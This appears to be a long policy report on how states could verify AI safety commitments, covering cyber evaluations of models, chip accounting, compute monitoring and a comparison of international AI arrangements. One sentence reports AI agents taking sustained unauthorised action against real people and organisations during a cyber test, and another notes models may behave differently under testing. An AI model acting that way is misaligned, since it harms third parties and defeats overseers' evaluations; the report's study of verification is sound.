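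The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro on 70 short cyber tasks, with five attempts at each, and on longer simulated attacks. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that the two models trailed the frontier by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models through most of 2025. CAISI's estimate of eight months for V4 Pro is consistent with this, because CAISI measured several kinds of ability and UK AISI measured only cyber ability. UK AISI made little effort to get the models' best performance, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

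Testing a model through a public service, without its weights, gives weaker evidence. UK AISI and CAISI jointly examined Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in July 2026, before its weights were due to be released. They ran only some cyber tests because of how the model was hosted. In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result does not show that the model could break into a well-protected company.

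These tests can show that a released model is dangerous, but not whether the developer tested it first or what the developer's government requires. Models may also behave differently during a test than in ordinary use. A developer that does not publish a model's weights can add filters to its service or close the testers' accounts.

### Chips, buildings and electricity

Advanced chips are easier to track than software because few factories can make them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a count of fewer than two dozen factories for chips more advanced than the 14-nanometre generation as of 2023. The makers know what they sold and to whom. Customs data can show unusual flows through third countries, which may point to smuggling.

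Sales records identify the first buyer more reliably than the final user. According to Business Today's *Nvidia chip row effect?*, President Trump ordered a crackdown in November 2026 on companies suspected of illegally transferring Nvidia chips to China, the third such order that year. A registry that numbered each chip and tracked it from factory to destruction would help, but owners would have to report transfers. Foreign sales records also miss chips that a state makes for itself.

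Satellites can photograph a large data centre under construction, and infrared images can reveal its heat. Its electricity use roughly indicates how much computing it could do, but power data alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. Ansari found no published study of how often such methods would raise a false alarm.

Smaller training runs are harder to see. BLOOM, an open model released in 2022, drew an average of only about 150 kilowatts during training. A frontier model needs far more power, but a developer can divide the work among several sites.

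### An example of chip accounting

Suppose exporters record the sale of 100,000 AI chips to a state, and the state declares 92,000. Each chip can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and training uses 40 per cent of that capacity on average. In 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, the missing 8,000 chips could perform:

8,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations

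The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. An outsider does not have to accept that threshold, but a group could use it to judge whether the discrepancy matters. The table also shows the time needed to reach 10<sup>26</sup>, a threshold that some researchers have recommended to the EU.

| Hidden chips | Share of recorded sales | Days to reach 10<sup>25</sup> | Days to reach 10<sup>26</sup> |
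|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 8% | 36 | 362 |
| 3,200 | 3.2% | 90 | 904 |
| 800 | 0.8% | 362 | 3,617 |

The group would have to account for nearly 97 per cent of the chips to rule out a hidden 90-day run above the EU's threshold, and more than 99 per cent to rule out a year-long one. A state can comply with 99,000 chips and still break the rule with the rest. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) argues more generally that an agreement with a compute threshold has to cover all compute above it.

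The missing chips might have an innocent explanation. If the state shows inspectors 5,000 broken or unused chips, 3,000 remain unexplained, and those would need about 96 days to reach the threshold. The gap can also understate the number of undeclared chips. If smugglers brought in another 5,000, the state would have 13,000 undeclared chips, of which only 8,000 appear in the exporters' records.

Power data could help locate the 8,000 chips. If each chip, with its share of servers and cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts, together they need about 11 megawatts. That load could be noticeable at one site but would be easy to overlook if split across ten sites using 1.1 megawatts each.

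Even a group that had found every chip would still have to know what the declared chips were doing to verify a limit on training. At the same rate of use, the 92,000 declared chips could together pass the EU's threshold in about three days.

### Leaks and traced incidents

Much of what the world knows about secret programmes comes from people who reveal them. In August 2002 an exiled Iranian opposition group revealed a uranium enrichment site at Natanz. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) were able to visit it the following February because Iran already had an inspection agreement with the agency. If an employee revealed a hidden data centre in a state that had joined no AI agreement, other states would have no right to visit it.

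An accident can also reveal what a government has not reported. On 28 April 1986, workers at a Swedish nuclear power station detected radioactive contamination, and the Soviet Union acknowledged the Chernobyl accident that evening. Tracing the winds showed where the contamination had come from. An AI-enabled cyberattack may leave no comparable evidence of its origin, and Harack and colleagues note that states often cannot identify who has attacked them. Even if investigators identify the attacker, the model used may have come from another country.

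Individual reports are more useful when someone collects and compares them. The IAEA has a database that gathers news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day, and its analysts confirm or discard each entry. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) recommends a public version for AI that would also cover patents and chip shipments. Independent researchers could build it without any government's permission. It would be incomplete, and states that control their press would probably appear in it less often than open ones.

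### What states and companies can choose to show

States that accept IAEA inspections list the nuclear material at each facility, and inspectors compare the list with what they find. Krawec's equivalent for AI is a confidential inventory of the chips, processors, memory and network equipment in a data centre. It is unlikely to be adopted at present because no international body has the power to demand it. Voluntary reports by developers are more realistic, since the leading companies already publish accounts of their models' abilities and risks.

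Developers can also let evaluators test a model before release. CAISI had completed about 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models, according to Jurnalul's *Guvernul SUA intensifică supravegherea inteligenței artificiale dezvoltate de companiile tech*. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that in December six American companies agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by the end of the year. Washington could learn a good deal about its own developers from these checks, but other governments would learn only what Washington or the companies chose to share.

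Inspectors can visit a data centre, count its chips and look for unexplained equipment. Ansari rates such visits as possible now, but they take many people and show little about what happens between visits. The most demanding form of audit in Ansari's review combines short-notice visits, destructive tests on sample hardware and continuous monitoring. The audit's designers say it is not yet feasible.

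An outsider may accept checks to get something it wants. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, designed its security partly to satisfy American export licences, and a spokesperson said that it offered "verifiable assurance against diversion or misuse". In October 2025 the United States was still approving chip exports to the Emirates only for American companies operating there, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025). It approved sales to G42 the following month. G42 had prepared for checks without knowing whether good security would be enough to get the chips, and that uncertainty weakens the incentive for other host states to accept checks.

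### Recording what the chips do

Most of the methods that can operate today give a coarse picture. Ansari's ratings for some of the main ones are as follows.

| Method | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing and usage records | Available now | They leave out computers that developers own |
| Power monitoring | Available now for rough detection | It cannot identify AI training by itself |
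| Visits to data centres | Available now | They are not continuous |
| Locating chips by signal delay | Near term, using software | A determined state might fake the signals |
| Counting operations on the chip | Needs research | Nobody has built a working prototype |
| Proof of how a developer trained a model | Needs research | The protocols are new |
| Joint approval of training runs by several governments | Speculative | Nobody has worked out who would hold the keys |

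To locate a chip, a trusted server sends it a coded challenge and times the reply. A signal cannot travel faster than light, so a reply within one millisecond means that the chip is at most 150 kilometres away. Someone trying to cheat could delay the reply, but that would only make the chip seem farther away. A network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years, by one estimate. This method does not reveal what the chip is computing.

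Proof of training lets a verifier check a developer's account of how it trained a model. The developer saves copies of the model's weights at intervals and records which data it used between them. The verifier repeats some segments of the training and checks that each leads from one saved copy to the next. If the developer had falsified 5 per cent of the segments, repeating 50 chosen at random would expose at least one false segment about 92 per cent of the time. But the verifier would have to see the data and the weights, which a developer would be reluctant to show to a foreign government.

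Harack and colleagues propose a way for a verifier to test a developer's data without seeing them. Equipment in the developer's data centre would compute a short code, called a cryptographic commitment, from the data passing through it. The code would not reveal the data but would no longer match if somebody changed them. The developer would later bring the original data to a neutral data centre that both sides had built and inspected. Computers there would confirm that the data matched the code, run the verifier's tests and release only the results. The tests could also remain secret, making it harder for the developer to prepare for them.

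The commitments could come from security features already present in some leading chips. According to the research Ansari reviewed, these features did not yet work across many chips at once, and a frontier training run uses thousands. Ansari cites an estimate that new features would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to reach enough chips. A government would also struggle to prove that a chip contained no hidden functions, because nobody can examine the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it.

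Alternatively, a separate device could record the traffic on the data centre's network. It can use older, simpler chips that both sides can inspect, and Harack and colleagues think it might take as little as several months to design and install. They acknowledge that its cost and difficulty at large scale are unknown. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) develops a version that records everything passing between a data centre and the outside world. This version does not try to find undeclared data centres.

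Harack and colleagues conclude that nobody can verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing today, but that five years of serious effort could make this possible. Ansari is more pessimistic, finding that the methods a treaty needs most are the least mature. They differ partly because Harack and colleagues rely on network devices, which Ansari does not rate separately. Neither forecast has been tested at full scale.

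A government could attack the devices on its own territory. Ansari thinks a state with specialist laboratories could alter individual chips, but not thousands one by one. A hidden flaw introduced during design or manufacture would be a more serious threat. The practical aim is equipment that shows signs of tampering, much as the IAEA's seals do, because unbreakable equipment is probably unattainable.

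### Which commitments leave evidence

The different kinds of evidence bear on different promises.

| Commitment | Visible without consent | What consent adds | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test models before release | Published laws, and the abilities and safeguards of released models | Test records and access to unreleased models | Models that a company uses only internally |
| Keep weights secure | Thefts that become public | Security audits and interviews with staff | Thefts that nobody notices |
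| Report serious incidents | Harm that reaches other countries, and leaks | Company logs | Incidents that stay inside one company |
| Limit training | Chip sales, large data centres and power use | Inventories, inspections and records of computation | Training across many small sites, and gains in efficiency |

A company that keeps its most capable model to itself could use it for research or give it to the military while outsiders test an older product. Devices that record computation could in principle monitor this use as well as training. But a government would be especially reluctant to allow these devices where its armed forces or intelligence services run AI.

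A company's security is hard to check from outside because a foreign tester could not lawfully break in to examine its defences. A long period without a known theft is weak evidence of good security, since the most skilled thieves can avoid detection. An audit by invitation gives better evidence, but only of the company's security at the time of the audit.

Looking for large buildings is a less reliable way to detect AI training when developers can split the work across many sites. Companies have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on computers on different continents, connected by the ordinary internet. Those models are small by frontier standards, and nobody knows whether the method can match training in the largest data centres. A developer can also rent computers from several companies and keep each contract below the level that triggers a report. Harack and colleagues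 therefore assume that verification will eventually have to cover small data centres too.

As AI methods become more efficient, the group learns less from counting chips. If better methods cut the compute needed for a dangerous ability by a factor of ten, 800 hidden chips would matter as much as 8,000 did before. A developer can also train a large model, never release it, and use its answers to train a smaller one that falls below the threshold.

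*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers a state that develops new methods in a small secret data centre and then uses them in its large, monitored ones. Inspectors could catch this by looking for unfamiliar techniques in the monitored training runs, but they would miss a state that did both the research and the training in secret. Such a state could not easily train the largest models, though it could do steadily more as efficiency rose.

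### Who should do the checking

National institutes already have the staff and tools to test models, but they belong to governments with an interest in the result. When CAISI published its 2025 findings on DeepSeek, the US Commerce Secretary said they showed that "American AI dominates". The tests may have been fair, but a Chinese reader had good reason to want someone else to repeat them. Any competent laboratory can do this for open-weight models by downloading the same weights, except for the tests that CAISI keeps private.

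Common methods make results easier to compare. An international network of institutes, which UK AISI helped launch, now focuses on the science of measuring and evaluating advanced AI, and it met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue its work on best practice. UK AISI has disclosed that AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during one of its routine cyber tests. A group that tests dangerous models therefore also has to check that its own laboratories are safe, especially if an accident could harm the state it is trying to persuade.

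An international secretariat could hold confidential declarations from rival states, as the IAEA does. It could also check a state's reports against the secretariat's own inspections and public sources, so that no conclusion rests on one kind of evidence. Its staff would come from many countries, which might make its findings more acceptable to China than those of an American institute. But states would have to create it and give it access, and needing their agreement could slow it down. Until it had inspection powers, it could collect public evidence and repeat tests on published models.

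Rival states can also develop verification methods together. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to compare ways of verifying limits on testing. The Open Skies Treaty lets members fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory, and the observed state can inspect the aircraft first or supply its own. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, conclude that research on verification may be among the safer subjects for joint work. Joint tests for dangerous biological abilities would be riskier.

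### What Norway's practice with warheads offers

In 2007, Britain and Norway began working on how inspectors from a state without nuclear weapons, such as Norway, could verify that a nuclear-armed state had dismantled a warhead. The inspectors needed to confirm that the object was what its owner claimed without learning the warhead's secret design. Britain could not share the design because the Non-Proliferation Treaty bars it from helping Norway acquire a nuclear weapon and bars Norway from seeking one.

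Britain and Norway developed an "information barrier", a device that measures the radiation from a closed container and compares it with agreed criteria. It shows inspectors only a green or red light, not the detailed measurement. In a 2009 exercise in Norway, the countries swapped roles, with Norway playing the nuclear-armed state and British staff acting as inspectors. A radioactive cobalt source stood in for the warhead. The inspectors also practised using seals and cameras to track the container through dismantlement, so that nobody could replace it unnoticed.

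Both sides have to trust such a device. The owner may fear that it secretly records the measurement, while the inspectors may fear that the owner has rigged it to show green. One solution is to build several identical devices and let the inspectors choose at random which one to use and which one to take apart.

A neutral data centre could serve the same purpose for AI. The verifier would supply a test of, say, whether a model helps with biological weapons, the developer would supply the model, and the centre would release only a pass or fail result. This would keep the weights from the verifier and the questions from the developer. A cryptographic commitment would replace the seals by showing that the tested model was the one the developer was using elsewhere.

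The exercise had limits that would also apply to AI. It involved two friendly countries and no real warhead. The device could confirm that a container met the agreed radiation criteria, but not that the contents were a complete weapon. Similarly, passing a test for biological knowledge would not show that a model was safe in other respects, or that the developer had no second model.

Norway and the United Kingdom both signed the Paris declaration, so neither would be a neutral checker between its signers and the states outside it. Both sides would have to trust the checking state, and it would need enough specialists to notice a rigged test. The same arrangement could let a state outside the declaration check the signers. If Chinese experts could confirm, without obtaining the model, that a British or French developer had kept a promise, China would have less reason to suspect that the rules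 were meant only for states outside the declaration.

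## Do today's AI arrangements reach the states outside them?

Governments can ignore most AI safety arrangements without consequence, and the measures that can hurt a state outside them include almost no safety requirements. The European Union's AI Act comes closest to combining a safety standard with a penalty, but it applies to companies that sell in the EU, not to their governments.

The Financial Action Task Force combines a written standard, states' own reports, outside evaluations, donor help for weak states and consequences for staying out. No AI arrangement applies all five to states.

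### The Paris declaration

Early news reports by Stanciuc and BetaKit each counted six governments and ten companies as signatories of the declaration of 9 November 2026. The official text, which the Government of the Netherlands published the next day, lists nine of each. It includes Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, which were missing from the early reports, and leaves out the Japanese company Sakana AI. BetaKit reported that the declaration was still open to endorsements, so the list may change.

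The signers have not yet written a safety standard. They promised to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models, covering misuse for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and loss of human control. They set no shared limit on risk, so a government can't yet point to a test result that should stop a release.

Developers promised to disclose what their models can do and which risks they know of. The shared repository of evaluation results could include stress tests and the methods testers use to try to make a model misbehave. But the governments did not promise to report on their own laws or how well they enforce them. Outsiders will therefore be able to learn more about the signers' models than about the signers' regulation.

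The promise on incidents is weaker still and does not oblige any government to warn another. The signers recognized the value of classifying incidents in the same way, sharing information about serious ones, and exploring whether a "cooperation mechanism" would help.

Governments committed to providing secure channels through which company employees and others can report serious risks without retaliation. These channels could produce information about states outside the agreement, because the large American developers also employ people in countries that signed.

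States that stay out of the declaration have no duties under it and lose almost nothing. They can still read the repository, and the signers want an existing network of testing institutes to make methods and results more accessible to countries in different regions. According to Global News, Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, has no objection to the declaration's content but expects it to fail without regulators to follow it up. The declaration is too new to show whether he is right.

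### The Hiroshima process

The G7's Hiroshima process collects reports from developers. In October 2023 the G7 published a voluntary code of conduct for organizations that develop advanced AI. In February 2025 the OECD opened a questionnaire on how these organizations apply the code, including how they identify risks, protect their models and handle incidents. The twenty organizations that filed reports in the first round included Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several Japanese companies, but no major Chinese developer.

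The OECD publishes the answers without auditing them, so they are weaker evidence than the scores countries give their own disease control, which researchers could compare with experts' scores. The process has also lost some political attention. Brookings notes that an update to the reporting framework came out in May 2026, but that the texts G7 leaders adopted in June did not mention it.

States outside the G7 can join the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, which Japan launched in May 2024 with 49 countries and regions, including the G7 members. A member such as Singapore supports the aims of the process but does not have to report on its companies or accept an evaluation. This is much less than a state promises when it adheres to the Missile Technology Control Regime, because an adherent commits to following the regime's export guidelines.

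### The institute network

The international network of AI safety institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

The members run joint tests to see whether different laboratories get the same results. One exercise compared models' safeguards in ten languages. Another, in 2025, tested AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) for fraud, cyber abilities and leaks of sensitive information. These exercises improve methods that some members have used on Chinese models, but they do not evaluate how a state regulates its developers.

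Kenya was the network's only African founding member, and the joint work gives its experts practice with methods that few African governments have. A state outside the network does not get this practice, though it can download some of the same tools for free.

China is not a member. According to Brookings, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology launched an international initiative in July 2026, inviting organizations worldwide to pool their tests and evaluation skills. If the two efforts remain separate, they may produce different results for the same model, and each side would have a reason to prefer its own.

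### Chinese developers and the Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. They promised to assess the risks of their frontier models before release, to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025. One of the sixteen was Zhipu AI, a Beijing company now called Z.ai. Two more Chinese companies, 01.AI and MiniMax, joined later.

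A developer can therefore accept a foreign safety standard even if its government has not. But the Seoul signatories did not set up a body to check whether they kept their promises, and each company chooses its own limits. In 2025 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks, none of them Chinese.

Z.ai published nothing about the cyber abilities and safeguards of GLM-5.2, so CAISI had to measure them itself. Other governments therefore cannot tell from Z.ai's publications whether the company kept its promise to assess the risks. It may have assessed them without publishing the results, since the commitments allow companies to withhold sensitive details.

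Signing did not get Z.ai better treatment from the United States. In January 2025 the Commerce Department added the company to its Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed companies, saying that Z.ai's research had helped modernize China's military. The decision may have been justified, but other Chinese developers could reasonably conclude that a safety promise would not improve their access to American technology.

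In December 2024, 17 Chinese developers, including Z.ai and DeepSeek, also adopted safety commitments through a Chinese industry alliance. A Chinese company's absence from the Paris declaration is therefore weak evidence that it rejects safety testing.

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 member states, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Non-members that helped draft it can join on the same terms as members, and the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel have signed. The United States has not ratified the treaty, so its only duty as a signatory is not to defeat the treaty's purpose.

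China did not take part in the treaty's drafting. It could join only after the treaty enters into force, and only if every party consents to inviting it. The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and had not reached that number by the end of 2025.

Each party to the treaty must report to the others within two years of joining, and periodically after that. The treaty also encourages parties to help non-parties act consistently with its terms and eventually join. Few AI arrangements mention such help. But no fund pays for this help, and a state that declines it loses nothing.

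The convention would also leave out much of what matters for frontier AI. It concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. A state could therefore meet all its obligations under the convention while its armed forces used a powerful model that no independent body had tested.

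### How the EU AI Act reaches foreign developers

The EU AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Developers outside the EU generally have to appoint a representative inside it. If a model counts as a systemic risk, the developer has to test it, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office.

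The EU's AI Office can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* contrasts these published legal powers with an American executive order of June 2026, which sets up a voluntary preview of new models for the US government and uses a classified threshold to determine coverage. A foreign developer can read in advance what the EU may ask of it. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and require it to withdraw a model from the market.

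Like port inspection, this works without the consent of the developer's home government but misses anything that never enters the market. Some of the evidence on models sold in the EU may also be poor. The code of practice that tells developers how to comply calls for "appropriate access" for outside evaluators but, as RUSI points out, does not define the term. Developers are also reluctant to let the AI Office in because it is a regulator.

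The first companies to sign the code, in August 2025, included Google, which did not sign in Paris, but no Chinese developers. Meta refused to sign. The Act's duties still apply to companies that reject the code, but they must show compliance in another way.

The Act gives foreign governments little reason to improve their own rules. If China or the United States introduced strict testing before release, its developers would still have the same duties under the Act. Mexico, by contrast, had to improve its aviation regulator before its airlines could expand in the United States.

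### The UN panel and dialogue

The UN's dialogue on AI governance is open to every state but has no safety standard. It is due to meet again in New York in May 2027, and the General Assembly has not given it a mandate beyond that session.

A separate UN scientific panel has 40 members from all five UN regions and a three-year term. According to Brookings, the panel's first report found that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent. The two main countries missing from the Paris declaration therefore have about 90 per cent of that computing power.

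The panel does not check individual states, and its co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they feared this would politicize its evidence. The panel could still give rival governments a common account of the risks. One of its planned papers will examine how well existing governance measures work.

In the consultations before the dialogue, governments ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups, including companies and researchers, ranked safety first. A group that offered training and computing power might therefore attract more outside governments than one that offered only a testing standard. The American representative in Geneva stressed adoption and economic growth.

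### China's proposed organization

China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, with a tentative headquarters in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement a year later. Chinese officials present the organization as a way to deepen cooperation on innovation. A Chinese action plan released at the same conference also covers computing, open AI development and "security governance", so the organization may eventually work on safety too.

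The number of signatures does not show what members would have to do or whether anyone would check that they did it. If the organization writes safety standards, the United States and many of its allies could become the outsiders. Developers might face two sets of rules, and a state that met one standard could still fail the other.

### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is an American-led partnership to secure the supply of chips, minerals and other things AI depends on. It began in December 2025 and had 24 signatories by the end of June 2026. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) lists five governments that later signed in Paris: Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom.

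Ten members signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November. According to the text, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces, the signers want to protect sensitive technology that could give a hostile actor a military, intelligence or economic advantage. They also want to protect infrastructure such as ports, energy systems and communications networks.

The declaration does not call on any state to test models before release, report dangerous incidents or limit training. It mentions the risk that someone might misuse a sensitive technology, and one of its five proposed working groups will deal with AI security and resilience. Either could lead to safety commitments, but for now a signatory could protect its chips fully and still let its companies release untested models. The earlier *Pax Silica Declaration* calls trustworthy AI systems essential to the members' security,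 but it is also non-binding.

Pax Silica does offer some help. In July 2026 the US State Department invited bids for three projects worth between $1 million and $50 million. The projects are to build a system that records where chips, AI equipment and minerals come from and speeds up their shipment, starting with a trial at Panama's ports. These records could also be used to account for chips under a safety agreement, although the US designed the system for trade.

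### The American chip rule

BIS, the export control bureau of the US Commerce Department, announced its rule on Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres on the same day as the San Francisco Declaration (BIS, 2026). The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) describes two main requirements. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in the United States and the exporter files monthly reports. They also need one to supply a data centre anywhere if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries.

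That amount is roughly what 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips can provide, according to an estimate in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If each chip performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and training uses 40 per cent of that capacity, 750 chips would take about 386 days to reach the EU's threshold:

10<sup>25</sup> ÷ (750 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4) ≈ 33 million seconds

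The American limit therefore applies to operations much smaller than most training runs that would pass the EU threshold. Splitting a run between several sites would not necessarily avoid the limit, because the rule counts data centres that share work as one. The rule also covers chips already installed abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that an operator may need new permission if it starts using them for restricted customers.

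The rule also deals with missing evidence. A data centre has to find out who directly or indirectly owns its customers. If the data centre refuses to give the exporter enough information, the exporter must treat the refusal as a warning sign and resolve the problem before selling. The EU's carbon charge also puts those who withhold information at a disadvantage.

The rule puts some pressure on governments too. When reviewing licences for the five countries, American officials will consider how effective each country's export controls are and how well it cooperates with American enforcement, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Imposes New Restrictions on AI Chip Exports to Five Key Countries*. The Commerce Department may also restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion. These conditions resemble jurisdictional certification, except that officials decide case by case and a country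 cannot know in advance what would be enough.

But the United States is judging how well these countries keep computing power from China, not whether they make AI safe. BIS says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions. In *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP welcomed it as a way to "protect America's lead in the AI race". A Malaysian data centre could train a dangerous model for an American company without breaking the rule, and a Chinese company would still face the restrictions however carefully it tested its models.

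A safety agreement could still use the same methods, because customer checks and records of computing power would help identify who is training large models in third countries. Shortly before the rule came out, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use. The timing suggests that the rule did not cause the decision, though earlier American pressure over smuggling may have contributed.

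### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The United States has also restricted access to finished models. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic suspended access for all customers rather than risk violating the order.

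Lutnick's order had more to do with safety than the chip rule did, because part of the dispute concerned a jailbreak. But the order set no condition that another government could meet, so Britain could not have regained access by testing models more strictly or protecting them better. After the G7 summit that month, the White House and Anthropic were working on a way to judge how serious such flaws are, but the other affected governments had no formal role.

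RUSI argues that the episode gives other countries a reason to build their own models or rely on open-weight ones, many of them Chinese. Singapore's national AI programme already builds on Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. If more countries do the same, the United States will have less to withhold when it wants something from them, including on safety.

### Members of one group, restricted by another

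Singapore's case shows that membership of one group can count for little in another. It helped to found the institute network and Pax Silica, and it signed the San Francisco Declaration on the day the US Commerce Department announced a rule requiring licences for chips sent to the country. Two days later, Singapore was reviewing the rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026).

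| State | Signed in Paris | Founding member of the institute network | Signed in San Francisco | Needs a US licence for advanced chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not in general |
| France | Yes | Yes, and through the EU | No | Not in general |
| Singapore | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, except for US-headquartered companies |
| United Arab Emirates | No | No | Yes | Yes, except for some approved companies |
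| Malaysia | No | No | No | Yes, except for US-headquartered companies |
| China | No | No | No | Yes, and officials refuse most by default |

Restrictions can also apply to only one part of a country's industry. Israel signed in San Francisco, but Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) warns that Israeli chip designers cannot qualify for the "authorized" status that would make production abroad easier. They need a separate approval instead.

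This is consistent from the American point of view, because a trusted partner may still have data centres that serve Chinese customers. But it makes the benefits of joining less certain. A government asked to accept AI safety checks in return for chips would want to know whether another part of the American government could restrict those chips a week later.

### Washington and Beijing

The two most important states outside the Paris declaration have begun to deal with each other directly. After President Trump and President Xi met in Washington in September 2026, China's foreign ministry said they had agreed to "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. The White House gave a similar account but called the technology "super intelligence" and said the leaders had agreed on that term, according to The Straits Times' *What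 to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

Stephen Wu, an investment fund manager quoted in the same article, asked how the two governments would define an incident and who would answer at each end. What the channel can do will depend largely on the answers. If AI agents broke into a Chinese power company from American servers, the US government might want to say at once that it had not ordered the attack. A channel for dealing with stolen models would need different officials and different evidence.

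The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for the two countries to work together against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said before the meeting that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

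The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported that China's statement promised more cooperation on AI but that the leaders announced no major breakthrough. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) makes a stronger claim in its title, but BigGo Finance is a news aggregator and neither government's statements confirm such an agreement. The leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

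China was willing to discuss safety in the same week it criticized Pax Silica, the American supply-chain group. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said China opposed dividing countries along ideological lines or forming closed groupings, VOA reported. The Chinese commentary *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (Science and Technology Daily, 2026) described Pax Silica as an "exclusive small circle" that was blockading the AI supply chain. China's commerce ministry also threatened countermeasures against the chip rule.

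These objections concerned a group that restricts technology, so they do not show that China would reject a safety agreement. The talks suggest that China may accept equal duties between two governments more readily than a standard written by others, but they do not yet show that either side would let the other check anything. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

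### The arrangements compared

The last column shows what a state loses by staying outside an arrangement or, for the two American restrictions, what a state subject to them can lose.

| Arrangement | Standard | Report | Outside evaluation | Assistance | Cost to an outside state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris declaration | Promised but not yet written | Developers' disclosures and shared test results | Of models, where developers consider it appropriate | Shared methods | None |
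| Hiroshima process | Code of conduct for developers | Developers' answers to the OECD | None | Little | None |
| Institute network | Common test methods | Results of joint tests | Of models, not states | Joint practice for members | Less contact with other testers |
| Seoul commitments | Promises by companies, which set their own limits | Companies' safety frameworks | At the company's choice | None | None |
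| Council of Europe convention | Human rights duties, with security exemptions | States' reports to the other parties | No inspections | Encouraged but not funded | None |
| EU AI Act | Legal duties for developers | Documents and incident reports from developers | By the AI Office | Guidance for companies | None directly, but its companies can lose EU sales |
| UN panel and dialogue | None | Scientific reports on AI in general | None | Under discussion | None |
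| World AI Cooperation Organization | Not yet clear | Not yet clear | Not yet clear | Cooperation on innovation | Not yet clear |
| Pax Silica | Protection of supply chains | None | Tracking of shipments, planned | Money for the tracking system | No stated penalty |
| US chip rule | Keeping computing power from China | Customer records and some monthly reports | Licence reviews | None | Slower or smaller supplies of chips |
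| US order of June 2026 | None that a state could meet | None | None | None | Loss of two models, even for allies |
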